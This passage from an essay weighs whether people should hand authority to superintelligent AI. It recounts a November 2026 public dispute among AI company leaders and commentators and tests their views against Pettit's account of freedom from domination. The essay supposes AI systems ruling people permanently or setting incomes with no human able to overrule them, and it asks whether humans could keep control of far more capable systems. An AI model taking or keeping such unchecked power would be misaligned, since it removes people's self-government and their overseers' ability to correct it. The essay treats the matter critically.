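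The reply is more convincing for people who could not use power if they had it. A resident with severe dementia probably gains more from a patient carer than from the right to vote out the manager, although she still needs somebody to watch the carer. Most adults could use such a right, and many would resent losing it even if they were comfortable.

### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, leaders of the big AI companies argued publicly over whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any person. In a Harvard lecture the month before, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had said that the industry shared a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026),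 he said that people in the industry agreed because they thought this was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on 18 November as his own view.

In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected an AI to rule people permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. He did not prefer this outcome, but thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco saw such a handover as one of the better possibilities.

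*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argued that once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, keeping people in charge is irrational, or even unethical. They compared this with driving, which they said people should largely give up if self-driving cars prove safer.

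Mills also listed earlier remarks by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems decide what makes sense to reward in people and distribute resources accordingly. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

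Anthropic's rivals had already criticised the idea of a handover, though without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not be "okay" with it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Elon Musk was bleaker, repeating his old prediction that people would become "like pet Labradors".

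Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that Amodei opposed letting AI govern but thought it clearly desirable in many cases to let it drive a car or design a cancer drug. Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". According to Castro, he also compared the question with old arguments for autocracy and said that even if central rule were more efficient, this would not justify giving up self-determination.

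Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his previous remarks on the subject, though Castro says Amodei pointed to essays and interviews where he had called for democratic oversight. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. The remarks that Mills lists don't establish this, because most concern particular tasks and the 2024 essay described one possible future.

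Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is useful, and Pettit could accept it. A patient whose surgeon is a machine is not under its power if she can refuse the operation. The distinction is hardest to apply to how much income each person gets, the decision that would matter most under full automation. An AI system that calculates payments under a law passed by parliament is doing a task. If it chose the amounts itself and nobody could overrule it, it would be governing, even if it were generous and fair.

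In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that any AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge. He thinks the proposed alternatives are either worse or too unstable to last, and that the only good one he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted to replace human work with machines, so the companies are already ignoring the democratic process that Amodei says he wants.

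### Which disagreements could evidence change?

Amodei, Altman and Wang all say publicly that people should govern themselves. They disagree with Mowshowitz mostly about whether people can stay in charge of AI systems much more capable than they are, and evidence could change that. His pessimism would be harder to justify if people could reliably catch and reverse such systems' bad decisions. Someone who would hand over power because a machine governs better disagrees with Amodei about values, since he says he would refuse even then.

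Pettit's readers can test why they object to unchecked rule by imagining a ruler who is certain to stay kind. If they no longer object, they were worried about risk, so they should care how often unchecked rulers have stayed kind. If they still object, they value freedom for its own sake, and that historical record wouldn't change their minds.

Whether people can find respect in sport, art and local life is largely a question of fact, as is whether children who grow up expecting never to have a job become bored and unhappy. But evidence can't settle whether a happy life that produces nothing of value to others is meaningful. Metz and Bostrom could agree on every fact about such a life and still disagree about whether it has meaning.

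Surveys can show what people want, which matters a good deal if people have a right to govern themselves. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports on a poll of just over 2,000 Americans, who did not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. They might change their minds after living in one. A country could try a fifteen-hour working week and go back to forty hours if people were miserable, but if it handed power to machines as a trial, people might not be able to take that power back.
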